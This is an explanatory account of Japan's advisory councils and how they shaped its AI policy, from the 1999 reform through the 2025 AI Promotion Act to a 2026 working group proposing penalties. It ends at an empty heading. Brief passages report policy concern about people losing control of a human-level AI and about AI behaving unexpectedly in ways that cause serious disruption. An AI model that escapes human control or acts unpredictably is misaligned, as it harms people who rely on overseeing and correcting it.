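# Japan's advisory councils (shingikai) and the making of its AI policy

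## What is a shingikai, and how does its advice become policy?

Shingikai are councils of scholars, business people, journalists and other outsiders who advise a Japanese ministry or the Cabinet. Officials often ask a council about a policy question before they draft a law or guideline, and the council responds with a report. Japan's AI principles, its AI guidelines for companies and its AI Promotion Act of 2025, which sets no penalties for companies, all passed through bodies of this kind. Understanding why these rules took the shape they did requires knowing who sits on the councils, who writes their papers and who can change the text after the councils finish.

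### Two legal forms

Strictly speaking, a shingikai is an advisory council established by a law or cabinet order. Article 8 of the National Government Organization Act provides for such councils in the ministries, and Articles 37 and 54 of the Cabinet Office Act do the same for the Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across ministries under the prime minister. Examples include the Industrial Structure Council at the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry and the Legislative Council at the Ministry of Justice.

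Ministries also convene informal expert panels, which have no basis in law. To create one, a minister approves a short paper and invites a group of outsiders to meet several times under one name, often kentōkai or kenkyūkai (study group) or kaigi (conference). Japanese writers have long called these panels "private" advisory bodies. Ehud Harari, in *Mass Media Participation in Japanese Public Policy Network Organizations*, considers the label misleading because a public authority forms them, just as it forms the statutory councils.

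The rules for both forms come from the Cabinet of Japan's *審議会等の整理合理化に関する基本的計画* (1999), a basic plan for cutting and rationalising the councils, adopted by Cabinet decision that April. Under the plan, an informal panel is a place to exchange views, and several rules are meant to keep it from being mistaken for a council. Officials may not write that they "establish" a panel, name it a shingikai, chōsakai or iinkai, fix its size or voting procedure, or give its conclusions a title that suggests a collective verdict. Officials still follow some of these rules. When Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi created an administrative reform council in January 2026, the one-page founding paper, the Cabinet Secretariat's *行政改革推進会議の開催について* (2026), used the verb for "hold" a meeting rather than the one for "establish".

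The legal form matters most for appointments. A law or cabinet order fixes a statutory council's remit and its members' qualifications, and the minister must aim for a fair balance of opinion and experience. By contrast, the minister simply chooses the members of a panel. Takaichi's paper reserves seats for people with outstanding insight into administrative reform "whom the prime minister names", and leaves almost everything else to the prime minister as chair. In June 2024 senior officials from all ministries tightened this practice slightly. Under their agreement, the Government of Japan's *審議会等及び懇談会等行政運営上の会合の運営について* (2024), ministers should be able to explain why they convened a panel and why they picked its members. The agreement does not extend the duty of balance to panels.

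A statutory council also lasts until the government changes the law or order behind it, whereas a minister can end a panel with a signature or stop calling meetings. The two disclose similar information. Statutory councils publish their members' names and, as a rule, make either their meetings or their minutes public. A council that closes both has to give its reason and publish a summary. Panels follow the same practice, and the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' note *懇談会等行政運営上の会合における発言者の氏名について* (2005) adds that their minutes should name each speaker, official or not, unless there is a special reason to withhold the name.

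Harari, drawing on earlier research, noted that the two forms had become increasingly similar in membership and functions. Most people use "shingikai" loosely for both.

### The reform of 1999 to 2001

The 1999 plan was part of a larger overhaul of central government that Prime Minister Ryūtarō Hashimoto began in 1996 and that took effect in 2001. Under the framework law for that overhaul, which the education ministry (MEXT) reproduces as *中央省庁等改革基本法* (1998), the government should in principle abolish councils that deliberate on policy and keep only the necessary minimum, with broad remits. The plan's reasons were that critics accused officials of using the councils as cover and that the councils had reinforced divisions between ministries.

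In its annex, the Cabinet of Japan marked 121 of 211 councils for abolition, moved 18 to the new Cabinet Office and left 72 in the ministries. Abolition often meant a merger, since the remaining councils took over the functions the government still needed. For instance, the Cabinet kept the Industrial Structure Council but abolished separate councils on textiles, aircraft and information processing. Only 29 of the 90 remaining councils dealt with basic policy, the kind of work that leads to bills. Most of the others heard appeals or advised on matters such as standards and individual decisions under existing laws.

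The plan also set standard rules for membership. A council should normally have no more than 20 members, and never more than 30. Terms run for up to two years. Nobody should serve on one council for more than ten years in a row, or sit on more than three councils at once (four in special circumstances). Ministries should choose private citizens with relevant knowledge, keep former officials of the supervising ministry off the council unless it truly needs them, and let the members elect the chair. The plan set a target of 30 percent women within about ten years.

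Under one rule that directly affects industry, when members have a stake in the matter, those representing one side's interest should not hold more than half the seats. This is a modest safeguard, because it applies "in principle" and the ministry decides who represents an interest and who is a neutral expert. The plan's annex on informal panels sets no such limit.

### From a minister's question to a report

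The process formally begins with the minister's question, the shimon. Under the 1999 plan, the minister should set out the issues along with the question and, where useful, a deadline. The ministry therefore frames the problem before the council's outside members discuss it. According to Harari, the ministry's proposals usually emerge from complex consultations held before the council meets.

The minister then appoints the members, but according to Harari, the bureau (the administrative unit below the ministry's top level) actually chooses them. Bureaus tended to draw members from the same organisations repeatedly. About half of all councils had at least one journalist, and another journalist almost always replaced one who left, often from the same newspaper or broadcaster. Members cannot change the text at this stage, but by choosing them, the bureau can strongly influence which objections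 they will raise.

The secretariat's officials set the agenda, prepare the papers and draft the reports, and they control the text for longer than anyone else. Under the plan, ministries are to give this job to an existing bureau and avoid separate secretariats unless there is a special need. Most councils therefore have no staff of their own. The officials who write the background papers work for the ministry that requested the advice, and often for the bureau that will draft the bill.

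Councils may hear from companies, associations and individuals with a close interest in the subject, and under the Cabinet of Japan plan they are to keep a fair balance when they do. People who want to be heard or have a complaint about the council go through the secretariat, which sorts their requests and passes on the results. A witness can suggest an argument or wording, but a council member has to take it up.

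The secretariat drafts the report from the discussion, and members ask for changes. Full members can vote, as can temporary members on the matter for which the minister appointed them. Expert members investigate but do not vote. Much of the detailed work happens in subcommittees. With the consent of whoever posed the question, a council can treat a subcommittee's conclusion as its own, so a small group may settle the wording. While it is still deliberating, the council reports its progress to the minister, who may give an opinion in return. The plan says councils need not force a unanimous conclusion and suggests printing competing opinions side by side.

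Ministries often publish the draft for public comment before the council finishes. Anyone can comment, but the secretariat summarizes the comments and proposes any amendments, which the council can accept or reject. Under the 1999 plan, ministries were supposed to seek written comments, hold public hearings or consult the groups concerned before resorting to a new council.

A statutory council's final report, called a tōshin, is its formal reply to the minister's question. The report is not binding on basic policy. The plan reserves that decision for the Cabinet or the minister, who can adopt the advice, adopt part of it or set it aside.

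### From a report to a law

If the government wants a law, the responsible ministry drafts a bill. Its officials can follow the council's report closely or depart from it, and they must find exact wording for choices that looked minor in the report, such as a definition or an exemption.

The Cabinet Legislation Bureau, the government's own legal office, checks that the draft bill is consistent with the Constitution and existing laws and accurate as a legal document, according to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan. The Bureau's *The law-making process* describes two rounds of review. The preliminary examination covers details such as the order of the articles and the use of individual words. The final examination takes place after the minister has asked for a Cabinet meeting on the bill, and the Bureau can still make revisions at that stage. Most of the Bureau's changes concern form, but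 a conflict with an existing law can force a change of substance.

Politicians make their changes to a bill before the Cabinet decides on it. The Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) has governed for most of the period since 1955, and under its system of prior review every government bill needs the approval of the relevant division of the party's Policy Research Council and then of its General Council. *2.2 The Policy-making process*, a guide from Japan Health Policy NOW, says that a bill without the party's support goes no further. No law requires this review. *Japan’s Problematic Administrative Reform*, an essay on the Nippon.com website, explains that it developed because bills without broad agreement in the majority party tended to stall in the Diet, Japan's parliament. The review then replaced amendment in the Diet and gave a veto to LDP politicians who represented important interest groups.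 Through them, an interest group can reopen a compromise that a council may have spent a year working out.

Some of these politicians belong to the party's "policy tribes" (zoku giin), which Curtis (2002) describes in *Politicians and Bureaucrats* as members who know one field well and use their influence for the private interests that fund them. Curtis also notes that politicians have few staff and depend on officials for information. Officials also approach politicians before the formal review. Masayoshi Takemura, a finance minister in the 1990s, told Curtis that he had pressed a policy on reluctant officials, then learned that they had already visited a former prime minister and the LDP's policy chief and won them over. The formal order of steps can therefore mislead, because officials may sound out the party while a council is still sitting.

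A bill that clears the party goes to the Cabinet, which decides unanimously, and the prime minister then submits it to the Diet. Ministers could in theory reopen the text, but the minutes of one meeting, the Cabinet of Japan's *閣議及び閣僚懇談会議事録* (2026), suggest they would rarely have time. On 20 January 2026 the Cabinet dealt with seven general items, two cabinet orders and four personnel matters in thirteen minutes, though no bill was on the agenda that day.

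The Diet can amend a bill, although the Nippon.com essay calls its debates in the years of unbroken LDP rule "a bit of a charade". Its committees can also attach a supplementary resolution, which asks the government to do something without changing the law's text. In 2024, committees of both houses attached one to a law on economic security information, asking the government to keep undue foreign influence out of policymaking. Within weeks, an agreement among senior government officials applied that request to councils and panels.

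### When a report becomes a guideline

Many reports never lead to a bill. A ministry can publish a council's conclusions, or its own version of them, as guidelines or principles. These are soft law, which sets out what the government expects of companies but carries no legal penalty. Hard law imposes binding duties that the state can enforce.

The choice between a law and a guideline also determines who can edit the text. A guideline does not need approval from the Legislation Bureau, which examines bills, treaties and cabinet orders. It also skips prior review, which applies to bills, and a vote in the Diet. Only the secretariat, the council members, people who respond to the public consultation, and the minister can then influence the text. Skipping these steps also lets a ministry revise a guideline quickly, which is useful in a field that changes as fast as AI.

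If the members come largely from the industry in question, the shorter route risks regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that apply to them to suit themselves. An informal panel writing soft law has the fewest formal defences against this, because there is no limit on seats for one interest and no later stage at which outsiders must consent. Legislation does not remove the risk, since organised industries also have allies in the party review that a bill has to pass.

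### How many councils there are

Under the 1999 plan, ministries were not to create new policy councils except in cases of special need. The number of statutory councils has still risen from the 90 left after the cuts, partly because the government added new types, such as bodies to evaluate public agencies. The Cabinet Secretariat's *審議会等一覧* (2024) lists 136 as of April 2024, far below the 211 of 1999.

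The number of councils has grown faster at the centre of government, where most can be set up without legislation. The Cabinet Secretariat, the prime minister's coordinating staff, had 88 councils under the prime minister or the chief cabinet secretary on 26 November 2025, up from 39 in January 2015, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Reducing Govt Councils* (2025). These figures are not comparable with the count of statutory councils, since many of the 88 are meetings of ministers with no outside experts. But the Nippon.com essay, written while Shinzō Abe was prime minister, reports the same trend among expert panels, which his government set up in large numbers, mostly without legislation. The 1999 reform may have encouraged this, because it made new statutory councils hard to justify but left the prime minister free to call a panel.

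Takaichi, who took office in October 2025, set out to reverse the growth. Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara told a Diet committee in November that the government had too many such bodies and needed to be more efficient, the Yomiuri newspaper reported in Asia News Network's *Japan’s chief cabinet secretary Kihara orders streamlining of government structure* (2025). Jiji Press found officials who covered several councils at once and still had to report on dormant ones. On 20 January 2026 the government announced in the Cabinet Secretariat and Cabinet Office's *内閣官房・内閣府の見直しについて* (2026) that it was abolishing 69 bodies, some with a delay. Another 122 will expire at the end of June 2028 unless the government acts to keep them. New bodies will face a similar limit after about two years. Bodies based on a law or cabinet order are exempt from the time limits.

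The cut is smaller than it looks because many of the 69 bodies had finished their work long before, including a group on the procedure for choosing the name of the new imperial era. A public-private council on the content industry is listed both as abolished in December 2025 and as continuing. The two dormant bodies that Jiji Press singled out, a council on the future of education and a ministerial meeting on hay fever, both survived with an expiry date. Earlier governments had made similar cuts. The Cabinet of Japan's *閣僚会議等の廃止について* (2023) closed a batch of ministerial meetings in almost the same words, on the grounds that they had served their purpose.

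The AI Strategy Council and the AI Institutional Study Group, whose paperwork the Cabinet Office had handled, were numbers 50 and 51 on the list of abolished bodies. Both had helped produce the AI Promotion Act before they were abolished.

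## Which councils shaped Japan's AI policy up to mid-2026?

Between 2016 and 2022, several ministries ran their own AI panels, which wrote non-binding principles and guidelines. From 2023 the work moved to the centre of government, where two informal expert panels, the AI Strategy Council and a study group under it, prepared the AI Promotion Act. The government did not give its main AI council a basis in a cabinet order until September 2025.

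### The ministries' panels, 2016 to 2022

The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, which oversees telecommunications, acted first. It published draft principles for AI research in April 2016 and convened the Conference toward AI Network Society later that year. The conference's work led to two sets of guidelines, which Ichikawa (2025), in *Norms in New Technological Domains*, dates to July 2017 (for developers) and August 2019 (for users of AI). The ministry intended the 2017 text as a draft for international discussion. By then, Japan was helping the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, prepare its own AI principles.

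The conference lasted longer than many of the bodies created after it. In December 2024 it held its 28th meeting, jointly with a panel on AI governance, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議（第28回）ＡＩガバナンス検討会（第24回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024). Observers from more than a dozen other public bodies attended, including the Cabinet Office staff who were drafting the AI bill that month.

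The Cabinet Office convened a separate council to write principles for the whole government. The council's Social Principles of Human-Centric AI (March 2019) state that people should not misuse AI or become dependent on it. A standing meeting of all cabinet ministers adopted the principles, giving them more authority than a single ministry's guidelines but no legal force.

By 2020 governments were turning from principles to how companies should apply them, and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry took the lead. In its July 2021 report, *AI Governance in Japan*, the ministry's panel preferred voluntary guidance to binding rules that would cover all uses of AI. In January 2022 the ministry issued guidelines on putting the 2019 principles into practice. Ichikawa treats these as the point when Japan settled on soft law.

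Ichikawa explains the choice partly by culture, arguing that Japanese people worry less than Westerners that AI will one day threaten humanity, so there was little demand for strict rules in advance. This explanation is only partly convincing. In a 17-country survey that the government later used to justify the AI Promotion Act, 77 percent of Japanese respondents said AI needed regulation, and only 13 percent, the lowest share of any country, thought existing rules made it safe to use. Respondents were dissatisfied with existing rules, though they may still worry little about distant threats, since the questions were about AI in general. Ichikawa also gives the practical reasons that Japanese law makes precautionary rules hard to enact and that statutes are slow to change, but concedes that guidelines often fail to reach small companies and do nothing to stop malicious users.

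Meanwhile another series of councils wrote national strategies, mainly about research, skills and investment. Prime Minister Shinzō Abe ordered the strategy of 2017, and new councils wrote replacements in 2019 and 2022. The last of these councils, the New AI Strategy Study Council, had five listed members in November 2021. Its founding decision that September closed its meetings to the public in principle and let the chair withhold even the summary of a discussion. By Ichikawa's count, only 2.5 percent of the sentences in the resulting AI Strategy 2022 dealt with governance, compared with 24 percent in Britain's 2021 strategy. Ichikawa blames the repeated rewriting on staffing at the Cabinet Office, which had little AI expertise of its own and borrowed officials for short periods, mostly from the communications and economy ministries.

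### The AI Strategy Council and the guidelines for business

ChatGPT, released in late 2022, made the risks of AI a political issue in Japan. The government launched the AI Strategy Council on 11 May 2023, according to a timeline in *AI新法を読み解く* (2025) by Shinnosuke Fukuoka, a lawyer who later sat on the study group. Yutaka Matsuo, an engineering professor at the University of Tokyo, chaired the council. It reported to the same meeting of ministers that had adopted the 2019 principles.

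Only fifteen days later, the council issued a "tentative summary" of AI issues. It dealt mainly with the risks of generative AI, which earlier strategies had largely ignored, but it still relied on voluntary action by companies. The council's members were outsiders with other jobs and had little time to write it, but they had help from the AI Strategy Team, a group of officials under Hideki Murai, then an aide to the prime minister. The team's membership list includes fourteen other officials, from the Cabinet Office, the Digital Agency and the main ministries concerned.

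Ichikawa writes that in June 2023 the council told the communications and economy ministries to merge their existing guidelines and update them for generative AI. The result was the AI Guidelines for Business of April 2024, which replaced the separate texts of 2017, 2019 and 2022. The guidelines cover companies that develop, provide or use AI and set out ten shared principles, including safety, fairness, privacy and transparency. They also follow the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of international guidelines that the G7 countries agreed on under Japan's presidency in 2023.

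The two ministries revised the guidelines in November 2024 and March 2025. The AI Promotion Act did not replace them. While the bill was in preparation, a deputy communications minister said the guidelines should remain in use across all sectors after the law took effect.

### The study group and its interim report

Politicians were the first to push for a law. In February 2024 a project team of the ruling LDP outlined a bill that would require developers of advanced AI to notify and report to the government. Ichikawa thinks the team mainly wanted to spare Japan criticism for weak laws if advanced AI caused trouble somewhere in the world.

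Officials on the AI Strategy Team then wrote a paper for the council setting out possible approaches to AI regulation. The council considered it on 22 May 2024, in a forty-minute meeting with several other papers on the agenda, according to the Cabinet Office's *第9回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2024). Sanae Takaichi attended as science minister and later led the AI Strategy Headquarters as prime minister.

In July the government created the AI Institutional Study Group under the council, again chaired by Matsuo. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida opened its first meeting on 2 August and said the discussion would include whether Japan needed a law. He also gave the members four principles: balance risk against innovation, keep the system flexible, follow international guidelines, and make sure the government buys and uses AI properly. Jiji Press' *AI法規制で初会合 岸田首相「世界リードする議論を」* (2024) lists them, and the interim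 report presents nearly the same four as the basis of the group's deliberations. Kishida had therefore set the criteria for deciding whether to legislate before the members began discussing it.

The group heard from fifteen researchers, companies and others over seven meetings. A table in its report matches fourteen risks of AI with the Japanese laws that already apply to them. For example, copyright law covers some harmful uses of other people's work, and the criminal code covers fraud with cloned voices. The only risk for which the table lists no law is that people lose control of an AI as capable as humans.

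The report's central argument is about penalties. It accepts that they make rules easier to enforce, but argues that precise prohibitions take a long time to write and that Japanese companies are so careful to comply that they might abandon useful research for fear of breaking a new rule. It concludes that the state should regulate only where it cannot expect voluntary effort to work. It adds that a law can influence companies at home and abroad just by stating their duties.

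That last claim is the weakest, particularly for foreign companies. The same report notes that foreign companies supply most of the generative AI used in Japan, and that it can be hard to get some of them to comply. It calls for rules that clearly apply to them, but a duty without a penalty depends on the same cooperation that the report says can be hard to get.

### 26 December 2024 and the public comment

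The draft report went through three meetings in one morning. The study group met at 8:30 for an hour (Cabinet Office, *第5回 AI制度研究会 議事要旨*, 2024). At 10:00 its members joined the AI Strategy Council at the prime minister's office for half an hour (Cabinet Office, *AI戦略会議（第12回）・AI制度研究会（第6回）合同会議 議事要旨*, 2024). Ten minutes after that meeting ended, ministers and senior officials held the first session of a new conference on AI strategy (Cabinet Office, *ＡＩ戦略推進関係省庁会議（第 1 回） 議事要旨*, 2024).

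At the 10:00 meeting, Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba, who had succeeded Kishida in October, told the government to submit a bill to the Diet soon. He also announced an AI headquarters made up of all cabinet ministers, according to Jiji Press' *AI事業者協力へ法整備 司令塔機能強化、国家戦略も* (2024). Jiji Press and The Japan Times both reported that the council had adopted the interim report, but the Prime Minister's Office's *AI Strategy Council and Joint Meeting of AI Institutional Research Group* (2024) shows that the report was still a draft. Ishiba ordered a bill before the public consultation on whether and how to legislate had begun.

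The consultation ran from 27 December to 23 January and drew 4,557 opinions. About 2,000 individuals sent more than 4,000 of them, and roughly three quarters of these were about subjects such as false information and regulation. Another 340 came from 38 companies and organisations. Many of these groups asked the government not to go too far with investigations and certification schemes and to stay in line with other countries' rules.

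The council and study group met again on 4 February 2025, for thirty minutes. The secretariat had updated the account of American policy, added employment and suicide-prevention laws to the table of risks, mentioned foreign rules on labelling AI content, and added a passage on retraining and AI literacy. It told members the changes were not substantive, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025). One member argued that the state's duty to protect lives and rights can outweigh short-term innovation. But nobody objected to the text, and Matsuo removed the word "draft" from the title.

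### From the report to the Act

The Cabinet approved the bill on 28 February 2025 and sent it to the Diet. In its outline of the bill, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（AI法案）概要*, the Cabinet Office argued for a new law because Japan was behind in AI, with about $0.7 billion of private investment in 2023 against $67.2 billion in the United States, and because many people in Japan were uneasy about the technology. The Diet passed the bill on 28 May. Parts of the Act took effect on 4 June and the rest on 1 September.

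The Act follows the report closely:

| Subject | Interim report | AI Promotion Act |
|---|---|---|
| Central direction | A stronger central body, with its powers set out in law | AI Strategy Headquarters of all ministers, led by the prime minister (Articles 19–28) |
| National plan | A strategy or basic plan that covers both safety and promotion | AI Basic Plan (Article 18) |
| Guidelines | Government guidelines based on international norms | The same (Article 13) |
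| Harmful incidents | Government investigates serious problems, then gives guidance and advice | Government analyses cases where AI has harmed people's rights or interests, then gives guidance, advice and information (Article 16) |
| Companies | A legal basis for asking domestic and foreign companies for information | Companies that use AI in their business must cooperate with government measures (Article 7) |
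| Binding rules | Only where voluntary effort is not enough | No new prohibitions and no penalties |
| Later changes | Keep reviewing the system as risks develop | Government reviews how the Act is working and acts if necessary (supplementary provisions) |

Article 16, the closest the Act comes to supervision, lets the government investigate a harmful use of AI and tell the company what to change. If the company refuses to answer, the government can cite the duty to cooperate in Article 7, but the Act provides no fine or order to enforce it. Neither the report nor the Act includes the LDP team's proposal for compulsory reporting by developers of advanced AI.

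### What the drafting papers reveal

Legislative work was already well under way when the Japan Times wrote on 26 December 2024 that the government would begin full-fledged work on a bill based on the report. Papers the Cabinet Office prepared for the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, posted on a Japanese lawyer's website, trace the bill back to at least November.

The Cabinet Office's paper of November 2024 contains a bill of 28 articles in four chapters. The bill provides for a headquarters under the prime minister, a national strategy, guidelines based on the Hiroshima AI Process, investigation of harm to people's rights, and a later review. Officials had not yet named the strategy or the headquarters and put circles where the names would go. They took much of the bill's structure from a 2014 law on health and medical strategy. The Act as passed has the same four chapters, with the same article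 numbers in each.

The December 2024 paper fills in the names, gives every minister a seat in the headquarters, and already mentions guidance and advice in Article 16. The officials asked the Cabinet to decide in late February, and it did. The paper is dated only by month, so only the November paper certainly predates the 26 December meeting.

The text kept changing in January, while the public was still commenting on the report. Under December's draft, both research institutions and companies "must" cooperate with government measures. Under the January 2025 paper, companies that use AI still must, but research institutions need only try to. Officials also dropped "transparency" from the title of Article 13, but the Act's basic principles still include it. By 20 January they were answering the Legislation Bureau's comments on single phrases. The Bureau had noticed, for example, that under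 Article 8 citizens were to take an interest in "promoting" AI research, when the drafters presumably meant AI itself.

These dates are good evidence that officials had decided the law's basic form before the public saw the report and before Ishiba asked for a bill. They also make it unlikely that the consultation could have changed that form, because an opponent of the whole approach would have had to persuade the government to discard a bill that its lawyers were already refining.

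The dates are much weaker evidence that officials dictated the report to the study group. The group had been meeting since August, and the Cabinet Office served as its secretariat. Officials who had heard the members' views all autumn could have written them into the November draft. They also had reason to start early, since a bill for the 2025 session had to reach the Cabinet by about February. On the other hand, the explanatory part of the November paper does not mention the study group. It relies on the government's innovation strategy of June 2024, official statistics and opinion surveys.

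Politicians had also contributed before the report appeared. Kishida supplied the four principles, and Ishiba promised a stronger centre for AI policy in a speech to the Diet on 4 October 2024. The December paper cites that speech as a reason for creating the headquarters. Most plausibly, officials led on the timetable and the legal design within limits set by the two prime ministers, and any influence the members had on the bill's structure came before November. The dates don't show who decided against compulsory reporting, because it had already disappeared by then.

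### The headquarters and its expert panel

The Act's final provisions took effect on 1 September 2025 and created the AI Strategy Headquarters. Later that month the headquarters set up the AI Strategy Expert Panel, which took over the role of the AI Strategy Council. Matsuo, who chaired the council, also chairs the panel. Of the eleven members present at the panel's meeting on 5 December 2025, eight had sat on the council or the study group.

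The panel has a different legal basis, with a draft founding decision that rests on Article 1 of Cabinet Order No. 281 of 2025, which governs the headquarters. The draft assigns the panel expert questions, particularly on the Act's guidelines (Article 13), investigations (Article 16) and basic plan (Article 18). The panel can hear witnesses and form working groups.

In other respects the government kept firm control of the council. The prime minister appoints the members from among people with knowledge and experience of AI, although the members elect their own chair. The decision does not limit the number of seats or require a balance between industry and other interests. The secretariat is the Cabinet Office bureau that drafted the Act, with help from other ministries. Its officials now prepare the papers for the council, which advises on how to carry out the Act and, if necessary, change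 it.

### The two AI Basic Plans

The panel's first large task was the AI Basic Plan, which sets the government's overall direction on AI and lists the measures it will take. The headquarters prepares the draft, and the prime minister then submits it to the Cabinet. Since all ministers belong to both bodies, the same people approve the text twice. The panel advises before either approval, so outsiders can influence the plan mainly through the panel's discussions.

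The members had more time for this than the study group had at the end of its work. Their third meeting, on 5 December 2025, lasted two hours, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes. Kimi Onoda, the minister for AI strategy, and five officials from the secretariat attended. One of the officials had belonged to the AI Strategy Team of 2023. The government completed the first plan later that month.

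The headquarters moved quickly to replace the plan. It approved a draft of the second one on 10 July 2026, and Prime Minister Takaichi described it at the end of the meeting. The new plan's slogan is "Japan AX", short for AI transformation, and much of it concerns investment. The government will put public and private money into AI for particular industries and into robots and other machines that AI controls. Takaichi named three priorities: industries where Japan wants to compete abroad, work that suffers from labour shortages, and strategic fields such as defence and cybersecurity.

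The draft also reopened the question of AI rules. Takaichi said that powerful AI brought new dangers, including cyberattacks, and that the government needed to be able to evaluate such systems itself. The plan therefore calls for a stronger AISI, the public institute that tests AI models, and for a review of the AI Promotion Act less than a year after it came fully into force. Takaichi gave ministers specific tasks under the plan but did not mention the Expert Panel.

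## How did a working group bring Japan to propose penalties in 2026?

The government began rewriting the AI Promotion Act just over a year after it came fully into force. A seven-member legal review working group first met on 28 October 2026. Thirty days later the government had the outline of a bill that would let it give orders to AI companies and punish those that disobeyed.

### The instruction to review the Act

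Takaichi did not mention penalties when she announced the review and the second AI Basic Plan on 10 July, according to the Prime Minister's Office. The Cabinet approved the plan four days later with a commitment to "active and constant" review of the Act and related rules, as One Asia Lawyers Group (2026) told its clients in *グローバルビジネスと人権*.

In October the instruction passed through three bodies in a week. On the 22nd, at the first meeting of a new AI and Digital Reform Promotion Council, Chief Cabinet Secretary Kihara told Toshiharu Furukawa, by then the minister for AI strategy, to proceed with the review and strengthen AISI, according to the Prime Minister's Office. On the 26th, the secretariat showed the AI Strategy Expert Panel a paper listing the working group's members, task and timetable. The group was to consider how the law should deal with high-performance AI that endangers people's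 lives through misuse or unexpected behaviour, according to 日本時事新聞's *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示 AI法改正の議論や指標づくりへ作業部会* (2026). The agenda for the group's first meeting already included revising the Act.

The members could therefore choose only the remedy, which could have been better guidelines, wider powers of inquiry or penalties. Whether to review the Act and which dangers to start from were already settled.

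### The first meeting, 28 October

Joji Shishido, a law professor at the University of Tokyo, chairs the group. Akihisa Shiozaki, a state minister at the Cabinet Office, opened the first meeting by saying that the government would review AI law as a whole, and that simply choosing between tighter and looser rules was no longer enough. The fullest account is *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026), which the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 based on the Cabinet Office's papers and summary of the discussion.

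Members spent much of the discussion on voluntary inquiries under Article 16. They said the system worked in some cases and failed in others, and that it might be time to require some disclosures by law. They also noticed that Article 16 covers cases where AI has already infringed someone's rights, and asked whether the government should be able to demand a report when harm is only likely. Another gap was that the laws for particular industries mostly govern how people use a product and set no rules for developing and testing AI models.

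In several comments, members urged restraint. They said that existing laws on personal data and on particular industries could handle many problems, and that companies might hold back if they could not tell whether a new law applied to them. They also said that Japanese companies would carry most of the burden if the government could not enforce the rules abroad. But members also suggested some measures that went further than the later proposal: emergency orders and direct penalties for cases that threaten public safety, and rules for open-weight models (which anyone can download) whose developer is unknown.

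They also discussed how to distinguish high-performance AI from ordinary AI. The secretariat's papers described two foreign approaches based on computing power. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with at least 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, while California and some other US states set the threshold for a "frontier" model at 10^26 operations. One comment was that the computing power needed for a given ability will fall, so the law should also rely on tests of what a model can do.

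### The secretariat's draft and the hearing, 11 November

Two weeks later the secretariat brought a draft. It divided AI systems into those above a certain level of performance and all others, and divided risks into specified risks and all others. The secretariat saw a strong need for hard law only for the specified risks of high-performance AI. Existing laws and guidelines would deal with the other three combinations. The secretariat also separated companies that provide AI as a service from people who use it, and gave priority to rules for providers, because criminal law and industry laws already cover much of what users do.

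The draft had four elements:

- Companies that meet the criteria would have to take safety measures against the specified risks.
- They would report to the government so that it could gather information on those risks.
- The government could recommend measures to a company that was not meeting its duties.
- If necessary, it could issue a binding order, with penalties for disobeying.

The secretariat presented the draft as based on the first meeting. That is partly convincing, since members had complained about Article 16 and mentioned both orders and penalties. However, the summary of that meeting does not show how many of the seven members wanted penalties, or whether anyone opposed them. The secretariat took just two weeks to choose which comments to act on and turn them into a legal design.

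The group heard from six companies at the same meeting. The Japanese companies were NTT, a telecoms company; Sakana AI, a start-up; and SB Intuitions, an AI developer owned by SoftBank. The others were Google and the Japanese arms of Anthropic and OpenAI. The Cabinet Office had asked each company how it viewed AI risks (including cyberattacks and terrorism), what safety work it was doing, and what rules it thought Japan needed.

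*AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (日本時事新聞, 2026) summarises three of the companies' papers. Anthropic Japan said voluntary efforts by developers were not enough and supported government oversight and clear rules, limited to developers of the most advanced models. It wanted the law to require these developers to report serious incidents and to publish or submit a risk report every six months. It also wanted countries to accept the same model evaluation and the same report, and Japan to count reports made under the Hiroshima AI Process towards the legal requirement.

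Google was more reluctant. It warned against a rigid approach and opposed duties that apply before a company releases an AI system. If Japan did require incident reports, Google wanted them limited to cases such as those that had caused serious damage in Japan, and aligned with existing reports on cyber incidents. It also said safety standards should apply to every provider, whatever its size or nationality and whether or not its models are open-weight. SB Intuitions asked the government to request only the information it needed and to avoid excessive demands for trade secrets. It also wanted the rules to work equally well against services run from abroad, so that the burden would not fall only on companies in Japan.

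Kyodo News reported the plan for penalties that day, in a story relayed by the Chinese site Ifeng. The government wanted a way to deal with malicious companies that refused to discuss a problem after it occurred, and planned to publish the full reform by the end of the year. Kyodo added that officials still had to decide which companies the rules would cover, since different firms may do the research, build the model and run the service.

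### The outline, 18 November

For the third meeting, the secretariat circulated an outline of the group's conclusions on 18 November, one week after the hearing, and the members did not meet to discuss it.

The outline begins by saying that regulating the development or use of AI as such would be inappropriate, and that the policy of promoting AI should stay as it is. The new duties would cover only a few dangers that have become more prominent since the Act passed: the use of AI in cyberattacks or in terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and unexpected AI behaviour that causes serious disruption.

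For these dangers, the outline proposes "indirect" penalties. A company that neglects its safety measures could be penalized only if the government first asked it for a report or told it to act, and it refused. The outline is not entirely clear about when a penalty could apply. Its explanation mentions companies that ignore a *recommendation*, while its list of provisions for the law mentions those that breach an *order* or a duty to report. The difference would matter to a company that wanted to contest a recommendation.

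Two tests would decide which companies have these duties. The first is whether an AI system is capable enough to play a central part in causing serious harm, though the group would consider exempting specialised services with little risk. The second is whether people in Japan use the service to "a certain extent". The outline doesn't define either threshold. Foreign services that meet both tests would "naturally" be covered. A company that only builds another firm's AI into its own product would probably not have the full duties, because the original provider is better placed to make the system safe.

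The outline gives several reasons for moving beyond voluntary cooperation, including growing concern about AI-assisted attacks in 2026 and the laws already passed in California and the EU. The most specific reason is that some companies had not cooperated with government inquiries under Article 16. These refusals suggest a limit to the 2024 interim report's claim that a law can influence companies just by stating their duties. But the outline does not identify the companies, count the refusals or describe the inquiries, so an outsider cannot judge whether the companies refused a few minor requests or seriously obstructed oversight.

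### The draft bill, 27 November

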